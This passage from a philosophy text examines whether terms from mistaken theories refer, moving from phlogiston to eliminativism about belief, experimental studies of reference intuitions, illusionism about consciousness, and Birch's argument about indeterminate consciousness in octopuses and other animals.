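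Ladyman accepts that some of phlogiston theory's terms refer, but he denies that realists need to settle which ones do before they can answer arguments like Laudan's. Priestley's experiment came out as he expected whether 'phlogiston' in his report referred to hydrogen or to nothing. Ladyman thinks the case fits ontic structural realism, which holds that structure is what the world fundamentally consists of, not just all we can know of it.

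The phlogiston theory also got some relations wrong, including whether the metal or its calx is the compound. Ladyman's defenders need to be able to say which relations a chemist in 1780 should have trusted. This is Stanford's challenge applied to relations instead of things.

Structural realism still needs some terms to refer. The claim that inflammable air restores lead from its calx describes a real relation only if 'inflammable air', 'lead' and 'calx' refer to something. They do, because Priestley could collect the gas and weigh the metal. Realists can leave open whether 'phlogiston' refers as long as they have words like these for the things the theory relates.

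## From reference to existence: the dispute over belief

Chemists could describe their experiments without the word 'phlogiston', but we have no other vocabulary for everyday explanations of what people do. We say, for example, that Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Eliminative materialists think this everyday account of the mind may be so badly wrong that there are no beliefs or desires. They argue that because the theory is false, the things it describes don't exist, and that step depends on how words like 'belief' refer.

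### 'Belief' as a theoretical term

The best-known version of the argument comes from Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. (His wife, Patricia Churchland, wrote the account of how the old class of fires broke up.) He begins with the fact that ordinary people predict each other's behaviour remarkably well. They could not do this, he argues, unless they tacitly knew some rough laws connecting people's circumstances, inner states and actions. He calls this body of laws folk psychology. One of them is

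∀x ∀p (x fears that p → x desires that not-p),

which means that anyone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so. Here p stands for a proposition, such as that it will rain, and philosophers call fearing, believing and desiring 'propositional attitudes'. Churchland compares the law with one from physics:

∀x ∀f ∀m (x has mass m and net force f acts on x → x accelerates at f/m).

The physical law relies on relations between numbers, and the psychological law on logical relations between propositions. He sees no other difference in their form, so he treats 'belief' as a theoretical term, and holds that the laws in which a theoretical term appears fix its meaning.

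Churchland then gives three reasons to suspect that folk psychology is false. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and people have had to stop applying it to the wind and the sea, which they once thought could get angry. And it does not connect with physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, which increasingly fit together.

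The first two reasons are weak. A theory that does not explain sleep may still be right about belief, and Churchland grants that such failures do not yet show folk psychology to be false. A theory's age is not a fault either. People have believed for millennia that smothering a fire puts it out, and they have not improved on this belief because it is true. The third reason is more serious, since chemists could not fit phlogiston into their later theories either. But it depends on what neuroscientists will find, and Churchland concludes only that we should take seriously the possibility of eliminating beliefs.

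Pinder (2016), in *Folk Semantic Intuitions, Arguments from Reference and Eliminative Materialism*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The common-sense concepts of mental states are theoretical concepts of folk psychology.
2. Contemporary science shows that folk psychology may well be radically false.
3. So there may well be no beliefs, desires and so on.

### Which belief did the work?

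In a 1990 paper, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more specific case against folk psychology. They argued that in common-sense psychology, beliefs are separate states, each of which can cause a person to act or draw a conclusion. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* explains their example. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he could have used either belief or both, and there is a fact about which he used.

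In connectionist models of memory, which are networks of simple linked units, there may be no fact about which belief caused the inference. In the models that Ramsey, Stich and Garon discussed, the network stores all its information across the same connections, so no separate part of it is the belief about the hotel. Andy Clark proposed that we could still find out which belief caused the inference by asking what would have happened without it. Stich replied that this test fails when another belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly show that the belief about the train was not the cause.

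Even if Stich is right about this, the models contradict only one common-sense assumption about beliefs. When chemists learned that Dalton was wrong to think atoms indivisible, they concluded that atoms have parts, not that there are no atoms. Papineau asks whether connectionism would similarly show that beliefs lack the causal structure people expected, or instead that there are no beliefs. He holds that the definitions of theoretical terms are often imprecise, so past usage may not settle the question.

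Functionalists answer that a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role, whatever it is made of and however the brain stores it. Churchland objects that a similar defence could rescue any failed theory. A follower of Stahl could have said that being 'highly phlogisticated' is just being in a state that disposes a thing to burn or to turn to calx. Wood and lead are in such states, so the word would apply to them. But anyone who defends the theory this way gives up its explanation of burning. Functionalism is open to the same complaint only if folk psychology also makes claims about beliefs that go beyond their causal role, as the Clouseau example is meant to show it does.

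### From a false theory to no beliefs

Stich defended eliminativism in a 1983 book, but by 1991 he had come to think that the argument for it was incomplete, because 'common-sense psychology makes many false claims about beliefs' does not entail 'there are no beliefs'. A strict descriptive theory of reference would supply the missing step, but it would also imply that nearly everything else we believe in doesn't exist.

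Eliminativists can use a more lenient descriptive theory instead. On Lewis's definitions, 'belief' refers to whatever comes close enough to satisfying the common-sense platitudes about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that eliminativists expect nothing to come close enough. The argument then succeeds, but only if folk psychology is very badly wrong, which the Clouseau example does not show.

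On a causal theory, the argument fails even if folk psychology is very badly wrong. In a 1988 passage that Stich quotes, William Lycan wrote that 'belief' probably "points dimly toward a natural kind" that only a mature psychology will reveal. He was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory and say that we had been wrong about beliefs, just as the newspapers in Kripke's example would report that gold was blue.

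Ramsey, Stich and Garon had made the familiar objection that by this reasoning 'phlogiston' refers to oxygen. Causal theorists can answer that Stahl had no sample of phlogiston, but it is not obvious what sample of belief anyone ever had. We can point to Anna taking her umbrella, and perhaps to whatever state of hers made her take it. If the states behind such actions turned out to have nothing in common, 'belief' would be like 'gold' in Kripke's case where the original lumps are of many different substances, and people might reasonably drop the word. So a causal theory stops us from inferring that there are no beliefs just because our theory of them is false, but it does not guarantee that there are any. To show that there are, Lycan needs psychologists to find the natural kind he takes 'belief' to refer to.

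### Stich's change of mind

Stich at first looked for a theory of reference less demanding than the strict descriptive theory and more demanding than Lycan's. By 1991 he had decided that there was no correct theory of reference for terms from badly mistaken theories. Philosophers test theories of reference against their intuitions, or immediate judgements, about what a word refers to in a given case. Stich took this to show that a theory of reference is a psychological description of the unspoken theory behind those judgements. He doubted that this unspoken theory covers words from badly mistaken theories.

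Stich suggested imagining that the claims of a theory you accept prove false one after another, and asking at each step whether its central term still refers. He reported that most people who try this eventually lose any clear sense of the answer. If so, the eliminativists' claim that beliefs do not exist is neither true nor false once common-sense psychology is wrong enough to support their case.

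Stich admitted that he lacked the data to prove this, and 'phlogiston' is evidence against it. The phlogiston theory was badly mistaken, yet hardly anyone hesitates to say that there is no phlogiston. People may be unsure about the imaginary cases because they aren't told what replaced the theory, whereas chemists who gave up phlogiston had oxygen to replace it.

Stich's other argument was that reference may not matter much. The causal chains that connect 'Rebecca' with his daughter, 'water' with water and 'quark' with quarks are very different, and he thought that only our intuitions group them as reference. Slightly different groupings would give other relations between words and things, which he called REFERENCE\*, REFERENCE\*\* and so on. If 'believes that p' refers to nobody but REFERS\* to millions of people, he could not see why anyone should care that it fails to refer.

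This argument is hard to accept for phlogiston. A chemist who said that there was no phlogiston was telling people what happens when wood burns, and that did not depend on how many other relations the word 'phlogiston' might have to things. But this also suggests that the chemist did not need a theory of reference.

Stich eventually took a similar position. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he said that his earlier argument for eliminativism no longer convinced him. In 1998, he and Michael Bishop argued that even a proof that 'belief' does not refer would not show that there are no beliefs, unless someone also defended a premise connecting the two claims. In *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference* (2009), Jackson describes Stich's solution as rejecting the step that first brought the theory of reference into the debate.

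The missing premise is that 'belief' refers if and only if there are beliefs. If reference is a particular causal relation, somebody has to defend this seemingly trivial premise by showing that the word stands in that relation to something exactly when there are beliefs. A philosopher who found a mismatch would probably take it as evidence against the theory of reference. If so, we need some independent idea of whether there are beliefs before we can trust what the theory implies about 'belief'.

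### Granny's beer

Lycan also has an argument against eliminativism that does not rely on the causal theory. He borrows it from G. E. Moore, who defended the existence of material objects by pointing out that he had hands. Moore thought that any philosophical proof that there are no material objects must contain a premise less certain than the claim that he had hands. Lycan says the same about 'Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa'. Eliminativists draw on real scientific findings, but they also need a philosophical principle to get from those findings to the conclusion that nobody has ever believed anything. Lycan thinks no such principle could be as plausible as the claim that Granny wants a beer.

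Ann Wilbur MacKenzie objected that the connecting premise might be an empirical discovery about language. Suppose linguists found that 'S believes that p' entails 'S's brain has a live turtle in it'. Since there are no turtles in people's brains, it would follow without any philosophical premise that nobody believes anything. Lycan answers that realistic entailments are different. A scientist could easily refute the claim about turtles, but 'believes' obviously does not entail it. 'Believes' may well entail that a person is disposed, other things being equal, to assert what they believe, but it is hard to see how a scientist could refute that.

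Lycan allows that science can correct common sense. Physicists found that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, so in one sense it is not solid, though it is still hard and shows no gaps when split. He thinks 'believe' might likewise have a modest everyday sense and a more demanding one, and that only the demanding sense could turn out to apply to nothing. This seems the right response to the Clouseau example. If the models are correct, Clouseau has no separate inner state for each belief, but he still thinks that the butler is lying.

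### Dropping the word

Early eliminativists often conflated the claim that there are no mental states with the proposal that scientists should stop using everyday words for mental states and talk about the brain instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Richard Rorty's 1965 account of sensations seemed to imply both that sensations do not exist and that they are brain processes. Lycan and George Pappas pointed out in 1972 that both claims cannot be true, since sensations must exist if they are brain processes.

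Irvine and Sprevak's *Eliminativism about consciousness* (2018) distinguishes entity eliminativism, which denies that something exists, from discourse eliminativism, which proposes dropping a way of talking from science. The physicist Ernst Mach was only an entity eliminativist about atoms. He thought that they did not exist but wanted physicists to keep talking about them because it helped with predictions. 'Weed' is an example of the reverse. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category, which depends on what gardeners dislike and cuts across natural kinds of plant. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that psychology should likewise drop 'emotion', because it lumps together quick automatic reactions such as fear and slower states such as jealousy, which probably depend on different mechanisms.

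Churchland's evidence supports dropping 'belief' from science much better than it supports denying that beliefs exist. He complains that folk psychology explains too little, has stopped improving and does not connect with neighbouring sciences. These are good reasons to look for another theory, and they don't depend on any premise about reference. But Irvine and Sprevak point out that scientists seldom abandon a way of talking until they have a better one, so a discourse eliminativist has to offer a replacement. Churchland expected a completed neuroscience to provide one, but did not claim to have it in 1981.

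### Arguments from reference

The dispute over belief is one of several that seem to depend on a theory of reference. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009) describe a three-step pattern of argument. A philosopher assumes a theory of reference, uses it to show that a term refers, fails to refer or has changed its referent, and then draws a conclusion about the world or our knowledge of it. Some philosophers argue this way that there are no races, because nothing fits what people ordinarily believe about race. Robin Andreasen replies that on a causal theory 'race' could refer to something that does not fit those beliefs. Robert Adams and Richard Boyd use a causal theory of 'good' to argue that we can make discoveries about goodness much as we do about water.

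Mallon and colleagues ask how anyone knows which theory of reference is correct. They find that philosophers mostly rely on intuitions about particular cases and assume that other people share them. In 2004 four of them, including Edouard Machery and Stich, tested this assumption with Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmidt. They gave versions of the story, in English, to students in the United States and at the University of Hong Kong, where teaching is in English. In one version, John knows of Gödel only through the proof, and the students had to say whether he uses the name to talk about the real discoverer or the man who stole the credit.

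The researchers had expected the two groups to differ, because earlier studies suggested that East Asians classify things more by similarity and Westerners more by causes. On each version of the story, most Americans chose the thief, as Kripke would, and most Hong Kong students chose the real discoverer, as a descriptive theory implies. But up to 45% of the Americans gave the descriptive answer, and on some versions over 30% of the Hong Kong students gave the causal one.

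The 2004 study was small, with about thirty American and forty Hong Kong students, but Pinder judges that later experiments have made the evidence of a cultural difference reasonably robust. The study also included stories modelled on Kripke's Jonah example, in which the description attached to a name fits nobody because people have invented almost everything they say about its original bearer. The two groups' answers to these stories did not differ significantly. Eliminativism about belief resembles the Jonah case more than the Gödel case, because eliminativists say that nothing fits the description of belief, not that something else fits it better.

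### If intuitions vary

Suppose intuitions about reference do vary widely. Philosophers could stop looking for a theory of reference, but then no argument could start from one. They could instead choose a theory for its consequences, such as the causal theory because it helps scientific realism, but then they could not use it as independent support for realism. Mallon and colleagues therefore spend most of their paper on referential pluralism, the view that a word refers in different ways for people with different intuitions.

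On this view, a philosopher with descriptive intuitions could truly say 'Beliefs do not exist' while a colleague with causal intuitions truly said 'Beliefs exist'. They would not contradict each other, just as two people on the telephone do not when one in New York says 'It's noon' and the other in Paris says 'It's not noon'. Mallon and colleagues add that nobody knows their own intuitions about all the cases that might matter. They conclude that if pluralism were true, we would never know whether we agree or disagree with anyone about anything, which they consider absurd.

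This conclusion is too sweeping. In most conversations, descriptive and causal theories assign words the same referents. Two chemists who discuss whether tin gains weight when roasted are both talking about tin, whether a description or a causal chain determines what 'tin' refers to. Pluralism causes trouble only where the two theories assign different referents, and in those cases the speakers can describe their views in more detail. The two philosophers could agree that no state fits the folk laws well, but that some kind of inner state has been guiding people's actions all along. They would then disagree only about the word 'belief'. Andow argues in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism* that philosophers can in any case keep using intuitions that vary without having to become pluralists.

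*In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, by Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, denies that the Gödel experiments help decide between descriptive and causal theories. It accepts that evidence can test the two theories, but argues that a different kind is needed. Kripke's other arguments support this view to some extent. For example, his argument from ignorance, about people who know only that Feynman was a physicist, does not depend on what anyone says about Gödel.

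### What the experiments test

Genoveva Martí objected in 2009 that Machery and his colleagues had asked students for their opinions about reference, when a theory of reference should explain how people use names. A person can use a name correctly and have mistaken views about how it works, just as a fluent speaker can be wrong about grammar. To find out how John uses 'Gödel', we could tell him about the theft and see what he says about Gödel. If he says that Gödel was a cheat, he uses the name for the thief, whereas if he used it for whoever made the discovery, he ought to say that Gödel was the victim.

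Machery and two other colleagues responded the same year by asking people in India, France and Mongolia both whom a speaker using such a name was talking about and whether the speaker's statement was true. The answers to the two questions largely matched. This meets part of Martí's objection, but judging someone else's sentence is not the same as using the name.

Michael Devitt raised a different doubt. He considers ordinary people's intuitions weak evidence about reference. He trusts those of philosophers and linguists more, because they have thought longer about language, but would give most weight to what people actually say. Machery and colleagues had already rejected the appeal to experts in 2004, calling it "wildly implausible" that Western academic philosophers should be the better guide. The philosophers have also all read Kripke. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013) add that philosophers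 usually consult only their own intuitions and those of a few colleagues.

Kind terms matter more than names to the dispute over belief. In two experiments reported in 2012, James Genone and Tania Lombrozo varied both the description that a person associated with a kind concept and the concept's causal origin. Both affected people's judgements of what the concept referred to. The same individuals relied on both, so the variation in judgements did not come from a split between descriptivists and causal theorists. This undermines the simple two-group picture that Mallon and colleagues use to illustrate pluralism.

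Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon went on to ask about existence in a 2016 paper. They told people about the catoblepas, an animal that medieval writers described as like a bull, with scales on its back and a head so heavy it always hung down. No animal fits the description, but the reports came from encounters with wildebeest. People tended to deny that catoblepas exist, but others who read the same story were more willing to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest, which implies that catoblepas do exist. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon concluded that such terms are ambiguous, and that context can prompt either a descriptive or a causal reading.

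Their result fits Kitcher's view that different uses of 'dephlogisticated air' had different referents. It also suggests one reason the debate about belief is so hard to settle. When asked 'Are there any beliefs?', people are prompted to check whether anything fits the description, but when asked 'What did beliefs turn out to be?', they are prompted to look for whatever was there all along. Both questions are fair, but a survey that asks only the first will make elimination look like the natural response, and one that asks only the second will favor revision.

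### Choosing a concept of belief

Pinder finds it strange that a claim about the structure of the human mind should depend on what students in Hong Kong say about Gödel. He proposes to stipulate how 'belief' refers. Rudolf Carnap called this kind of refinement explication, which means replacing an everyday concept, for theoretical purposes, with one that should be more precise, fruitful, and similar to the old one in the ways that matter. The International Astronomical Union did this in 2006 when it defined a planet as a body that orbits a star, is massive enough to be round and has cleared its orbit of debris. A survey of people's intuitions about Pluto could not refute this definition.

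Churchland could likewise stipulate that 'belief' refers to whatever comes close enough to satisfying the laws of folk psychology. Pinder compares this with two other precise options, which are to give each folk-psychological term a single description, such as 'the state of holding a proposition true', or to stipulate that the terms refer by causal history. Pinder prefers the first option because anyone who grasps a concept defined by the laws can already use it to explain and predict what people do. Someone who had only the short description, or only a causal link to beliefs, would need to learn the laws separately.

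This advantage is slight, since nearly everyone knows the laws. Pinder also warns that the more precise a definition is, the more likely it is that nothing fits it. He considers the objection that a concept that applies to nothing is a poor explication, and replies that it may still be the best one available. He accepts that if another concept of belief did better by Carnap's standards and applied to something, we should conclude that beliefs exist.

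That is a large concession, because if Churchland is right about folk psychology, the definition Pinder offers him leaves us with no beliefs at all. The 2006 definition of 'planet' kept eight of the nine planets on the old list, and astronomers might well have rejected a definition that kept none. Pinder can say that the list of examples matters less for 'belief' than the concept's role in explaining behaviour. But if the folk laws are radically false, the concept explains behaviour badly, and a psychologist would have good reason to try the modest description first.

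## Whether 'consciousness' refers if the ordinary idea of it is false

Philosophers who argue about belief can wait for psychologists to find out how the brain stores information, but it is less clear what discovery could settle the dispute about consciousness. Two groups of philosophers agree that nothing exists beyond the physical world, and they could agree on every fact about the brain, yet one holds that phenomenal consciousness exists and the other that it is an illusion.

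A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee or has a headache. This is different from being awake. Birch (2022) points out that patients in a vegetative state still have cycles of sleep and waking, as crabs and fish do, and that we cannot tell from these cycles whether they feel anything.

### Two kinds of physicalist

Even a complete account of someone's brain during a headache does not seem to let us work out what the headache feels like. Dualists conclude that the feeling is something more than the brain and its activity. Physicalists deny this but disagree about why it seems true.

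A posteriori physicalists say that the headache is a state of the brain and that we have two unconnected ways of thinking about it. A neuroscientist thinks of it in theoretical terms, while the sufferer simply recognises it, using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept. People can't tell just by reflecting on the two concepts that they pick out the same state, just as they couldn't tell by reflection that water is H2O. They have to investigate, which is what 'a posteriori' means here.

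Illusionists say that no experience has a phenomenal property, or 'feel'. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) argues that introspection misrepresents complicated physical states as having simple feels. He borrows a comparison from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. A Penrose triangle cannot exist in three dimensions, but Richard Gregory designed an ungainly object that looks exactly like one from a single angle. Similarly, a brain state that looks unremarkable to a neuroscientist may seem magical to the person introspecting. Frankish calls the physical property that produces this impression a quasi-phenomenal property.

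Suppose Anna burns her hand. Both kinds of physicalist agree that a state of her brain makes her pull the hand away, swear and avoid the stove next time. They also agree that she can recognise this state by introspection and that it strikes her as more than physical. The a posteriori physicalist says the state is phenomenally conscious, and the illusionist says it only seems to be.

Many a posteriori physicalists admit that introspection misleads us about some features of experience, such as whether it is private or impossible to describe. Frankish asks what they think is left of a feel without those features. If only the quasi-phenomenal property is left, they are illusionists too. If they think something more is left, he doubts they can say what it is without making it non-physical.

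Frankish accepts that there are conscious experiences in what he calls an inclusive sense of the term, which covers the states that philosophers describe as having phenomenal properties, whether or not they have any. So he does not deny that Anna is in pain.

### Whether being non-physical is part of the concept

The illusionists' argument runs as follows:

1. A state is phenomenally conscious only if it has certain special features, such as being private, ineffable and irreducible to anything physical.
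2. No physical state has all these features.
3. Every state of a person is physical.
4. So no state of a person is phenomenally conscious.

Dualists reject the claim that every state of a person is physical. Brown and Papineau note that a posteriori physicalists could accept that consciousness requires some special feature, and then argue that a brain state can have it. These physicalists might say this about our immediate awareness of our experiences, but could hardly say it about irreducibility. So they usually reject the first premise, that consciousness requires such a feature. On their view, people have held a false belief about consciousness, as they once held that the stars are fixed in spheres. Illusionists think that the belief is part of the concept of consciousness, as being a fluid was arguably part of the concept of caloric.

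Frankish accepts the first premise mainly because people so strongly resist identifying feelings with brain states. If a phenomenal concept were just the concept of whatever we notice by introspection, we would not mind learning that it was physical. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that physicalists have to be illusionists, though he rejects physicalism himself.

Brown and Papineau reply that a very strong tendency to believe something does not make it part of a concept. People also found it natural to believe that the stars turn around the earth. Similarly, someone who sees a yellow square may suppose that the experience itself contains something yellow and square. Nothing in the brain is yellow and square, so the experience seems to be outside the brain. U. T. Place called this mistake the phenomenological fallacy in 1956. Illusionists take the appeal of this idea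 as evidence of what our concept of consciousness requires, but the idea could equally be a common mistake about the thing the concept refers to.

Frankish suggests how a concept could be tied to a real state and still fail to refer. A phenomenal concept might combine an ability to recognise some sensory state with a theoretical idea of a simple, intrinsic, immediately known property. It would then mean "this kind of phenomenal property". Someone using the concept would recognise a real state, but the state would have no such property, so the concept would refer to nothing. Frankish compares it to the phrase "that kind of ectoplasm" used by a credulous guest at a séance.

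This is in effect a mixed account of reference, which requires a true description as well as a causal link. On a purely causal account, the guest's phrase might refer to the cheesecloth the medium was using, and Anna's concept would refer to her brain state. Frankish can accept the causal link. In *Not Disillusioned* (Frankish 2016), he says that a concept may track a real property while radically misrepresenting it. But someone who looks at Gregory's object and says 'That is a Penrose triangle' has said something false, however reliably such objects produce the impression. The two sides disagree about whether Anna's word 'pain' is like 'Penrose triangle' or like 'star'.

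### Inflated concepts

It is reasonable to argue that there are no ghosts because ghosts must be immaterial and nothing is, but not that there are no heroes because real heroes must be morally flawless and nobody is. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, thinks that illusionists argue in the second way, adding a dubious requirement to the concept of consciousness and then refuting only the inflated version. Feyerabend did this in 1963, when he denied that there are mental processes on the grounds that the ordinary meaning of the phrase requires them to be non-material.

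Schwitzgebel puts some of the blame on philosophers who believe in consciousness. They often introduce it as the stream of experience that everyone has, and then add that it is irreducible or that we know it infallibly. Readers can easily mistake these added claims for part of the definition. But Schwitzgebel holds that the minority of philosophers who accept them have no right to decide what a shared word means.

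Schwitzgebel conjectures that most of this minority would still believe in consciousness if they had to give up their theories of it, whereas people who gave up magic would stop believing in witches. Papineau once proposed testing what a term's definition includes by asking whether people would still believe in the thing after giving up their theory of it, and Schwitzgebel expects this test to favour revision. He imagines a sixteenth-century astronomer who announces that Copernicus has disproved the existence of the earth, because the earth is by definition the motionless centre of the universe. Many people did believe that the earth was motionless, and some scholars had even defined it that way, but they gave up the definition and went on believing that the earth existed.

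To avoid inflating the concept, Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by examples, as he did in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016). His positive examples include the coloured patterns you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, the tune of 'Happy Birthday' when you imagine it, the fear you feel after a near-accident on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fat in your gut, and your ability to say what six times four is at a time when you are not thinking about it. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. The definition leaves open whether this feature is physical and whether snails have it.

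### Whether examples are enough

Examples alone cannot determine which feature a word refers to, because any set of examples has many features in common. Schwitzgebel accepts this. If he teaches his eight-year-old daughter the word 'rectangle' by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, all in blue ink, she could in principle conclude that rectangles have to be blue or on the left. The lesson works because children don't think like that. He likewise relies on his readers to notice one obvious feature of the experiences he lists, and he admits that his definition fails if there is no such feature or if the examples are a hodgepodge.

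The solution to the qua problem for 'gold' leaves it to chemists to find out what the samples have in common. Schwitzgebel's solution instead asks readers to pick out the obvious common feature. He rules out features that only scientists would think of, and the tendency to judge that one is having wonderful experiences. But readers rely on introspection to tell which feature is obvious, and if introspection misrepresents our experiences, the feature that seems obvious to everyone may be one that no experience has.

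Frankish answers that Schwitzgebel has found a good neutral description of what theories of consciousness should explain. He agrees that the positive examples exist and can agree that they share a property, which in his view is the one that makes us judge that they have phenomenal properties. The definition is innocent enough for an illusionist to accept, so it does not show that illusionism is false. Schwitzgebel replies that he cannot see why a definition by example should be less substantive than one that includes a theory.

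In practice, the definition has been easy to combine with illusionism. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) investigated which animals deserve moral concern for a grant-making organisation. He defined consciousness by examples and assumed that illusionism is true. He tentatively concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects probably are not. He could also have said that phenomenal properties do not exist, but this made no difference to his investigation.

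### Whether either side is right

Brown and Papineau conclude that past usage favours neither side. It allows physicalists to say either that conscious states are brain states or that there are no conscious states. Until the later twentieth century, most people who thought about conscious states were confident that they were not physical, so they had no reason to decide whether being non-physical was part of the concept. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and definitions of phenomenal consciousness*, also argues that the two sides attach different meanings to "consciousness".

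Brown and Papineau think some questions about consciousness are not merely verbal. In one well-known thought experiment, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and then sees something red. We can ask, without using the word 'conscious', whether she learns of a new feature of the world. If she does, that is a serious problem for physicalism and for both sides of this dispute.

Brown and Papineau also consider a world where some people have non-physical souls that give them mental lives, while others are purely physical but show the same signs of itches and pains. If we would say that only the people with souls were conscious, being non-physical would seem to be part of the concept of consciousness. They see no reason to say this unless we already accept the illusionists' reading. But if most people would count both groups as conscious, that is evidence for the a posteriori physicalists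 and against the claim that usage leaves the matter open.

A more serious objection is that we know our own experiences directly. Physicists could coherently decide that caloric did not exist because nobody had been in direct contact with it. Anna cannot coherently decide that her pain does not exist, because if she seems to herself to be in pain, she is in pain. The philosopher John Searle wrote of consciousness that "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

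Frankish thinks this confuses two senses of 'seem'. If seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels like pain, then it does involve a feel. But illusionists mean that Anna's brain represents her as having a feel, and it could do that even if she has none. Some realists, including David Chalmers, answer that we are directly acquainted with our phenomenal properties, with no intervening process that could go wrong. Frankish objects that Anna still has to represent a feel to think or talk about it, and representations can be wrong.

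He also cites Daniel Dennett's argument from change blindness. People can fail to notice that a patch in a picture keeps changing colour if a brief blank hides each change. If their experience of the patch changed too, they were wrong about their own experience, and if it did not, their experience seems to depend on what they judged. This makes it doubtful that we know our experiences infallibly, but it does not show that the viewers had no experience of the patch.

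How much direct knowledge helps the a posteriori physicalist depends on what we know directly. Suppose Anna knows directly only that she is in some state she can recognise. Illusionists accept this too, and the qua problem remains, because the state has many properties and her word could name any of them. Suppose instead that introspection reveals the whole nature of her pain. Introspection reveals nothing about neurons, so her pain would not be a brain state, and both kinds of physicalist would be wrong. A claim between these two is that Anna is more certain that her pain exists than of anything about its nature. This does favour the a posteriori physicalist, because a speaker who would keep the word 'pain' whatever she learned about pain has not made being non-physical a condition of using it.

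So Brown and Papineau's conclusion seems less plausible for the everyday word 'conscious' than for the philosophers' term 'phenomenal property'. Even Frankish still wants to say that people are conscious in the inclusive sense. 'Phenomenal property' is a theoretical term that philosophers have introduced in several incompatible ways, so their usage probably hasn't settled what it requires.

### Two candidates for consciousness

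Even if the a posteriori physicalists are right that 'consciousness' refers, they still have to say which physical property it refers to. Birch, developing an argument of Papineau's, thinks the word may not refer to any one property in particular, and that this matters for ethics.

He supposes that scientists eventually find a functional property, F, that in humans all and only conscious states have. F might be entry to a 'global workspace', which makes information available to many systems in the brain at once. Scientists also find the neuronal mechanism, N, that produces F in humans. There is good evidence that N involves the neocortex, a part of the brain that evolved after mammals split from other animals. N may therefore be unique to mammals, while birds, fish and octopuses may have F through different mechanisms.

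Every human state with F also has N, so people apply 'conscious' to their own states correctly whichever property it names. A posteriori physicalists reject most of the beliefs that might have distinguished the two properties. Deferring to experts does not distinguish them either, since textbooks explain consciousness by referring readers to their own experience. The case resembles Field's example of 'heavier than', whose old use did not settle whether it meant having more mass or weighing more.

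Birch's argument has three premises:

1. If a being's interests register in its conscious experience, they deserve higher moral priority than those of a similarly behaving being that is not conscious.
2. For many animals other than mammals, whether their interests register in this way depends on whether their good and bad states are phenomenally conscious.
3. 'Phenomenal consciousness' is indeterminate between N, which these animals lack, and F, which many of them have.
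4. So for many of these animals, it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

The octopus is one of Birch's examples. In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. They groomed the spot until she numbed it with lidocaine. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had received the acid and to prefer the one where they had received the lidocaine. Octopuses evidently have states that represent injury as bad. If Birch is right, further experiments might show that these states have F and lack N, and there would still be no fact about whether they are conscious.

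### Where the argument can be resisted

Someone could reject the moral premise and say that representing things as good or bad is enough to give an animal higher priority, whether or not it is conscious. Birch answers that a simple reinforcement learning program, which adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, also represents value, and few people think its interests matter for that reason.

Nicholas Shea offers a way to choose between F and N. He proposed in 2012 that our concept of consciousness refers to whatever property explains why the predictions we make with it succeed. One such prediction is that I am likely to remember a face later if I saw it consciously, and very unlikely to if I saw it unconsciously. Birch replies that F and N explain this success equally well, one in terms of functions and the other in terms of neurons. To choose between them, we would need successful predictions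 about how consciousness affects memory in a creature with F but not N, such as an insect. But we could not call those predictions successful without assuming that the insect is conscious.

The argument also depends on facts about brains that nobody has yet established. If it turned out that F required something very like a neocortex, or that birds also had N, the two properties would apply to many of the same animals, and the choice between them would matter less.

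Another response is to give up a posteriori physicalism. Dualists keep the ordinary beliefs about consciousness and think a special property fits those beliefs, so they can easily say what the word refers to. But they have to show that this property exists and explain how we could tell whether an octopus has it. Functionalists who define consciousness by its causal role also avoid Birch's version of the problem, but "consciousness" as they use it may be ambiguous between the role and the state that plays it in humans.

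Finally, someone could accept the conclusion and look for a rule about how to treat these animals. Birch considers four.

| Rule for an animal that is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| We may treat it either way, as long as we are consistent from then on. | One arbitrary choice would decide how we treat birds, fish and many other animals. |
| We must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, with no distinction between it and a definitely conscious animal. | If we could save only one of the two from torture, we would have no reason to choose the definitely conscious one. |
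| We must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, but the interests of definitely conscious animals always come first. | We would be favouring animals just because they share our neuronal mechanism. |
| We must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, but give extra weight to definitely conscious animals. | We would again be favouring our own mechanism, and we would need a non-arbitrary amount of extra weight. |

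Birch imagines birds that evolve a human capacity for introspection and ethics to show what is wrong with favouring our own mechanism. Their word for consciousness would be indeterminate between F and their own neuronal mechanism. Under the most permissive rule, they could choose their own mechanism as its referent and treat humans as if we were not conscious.

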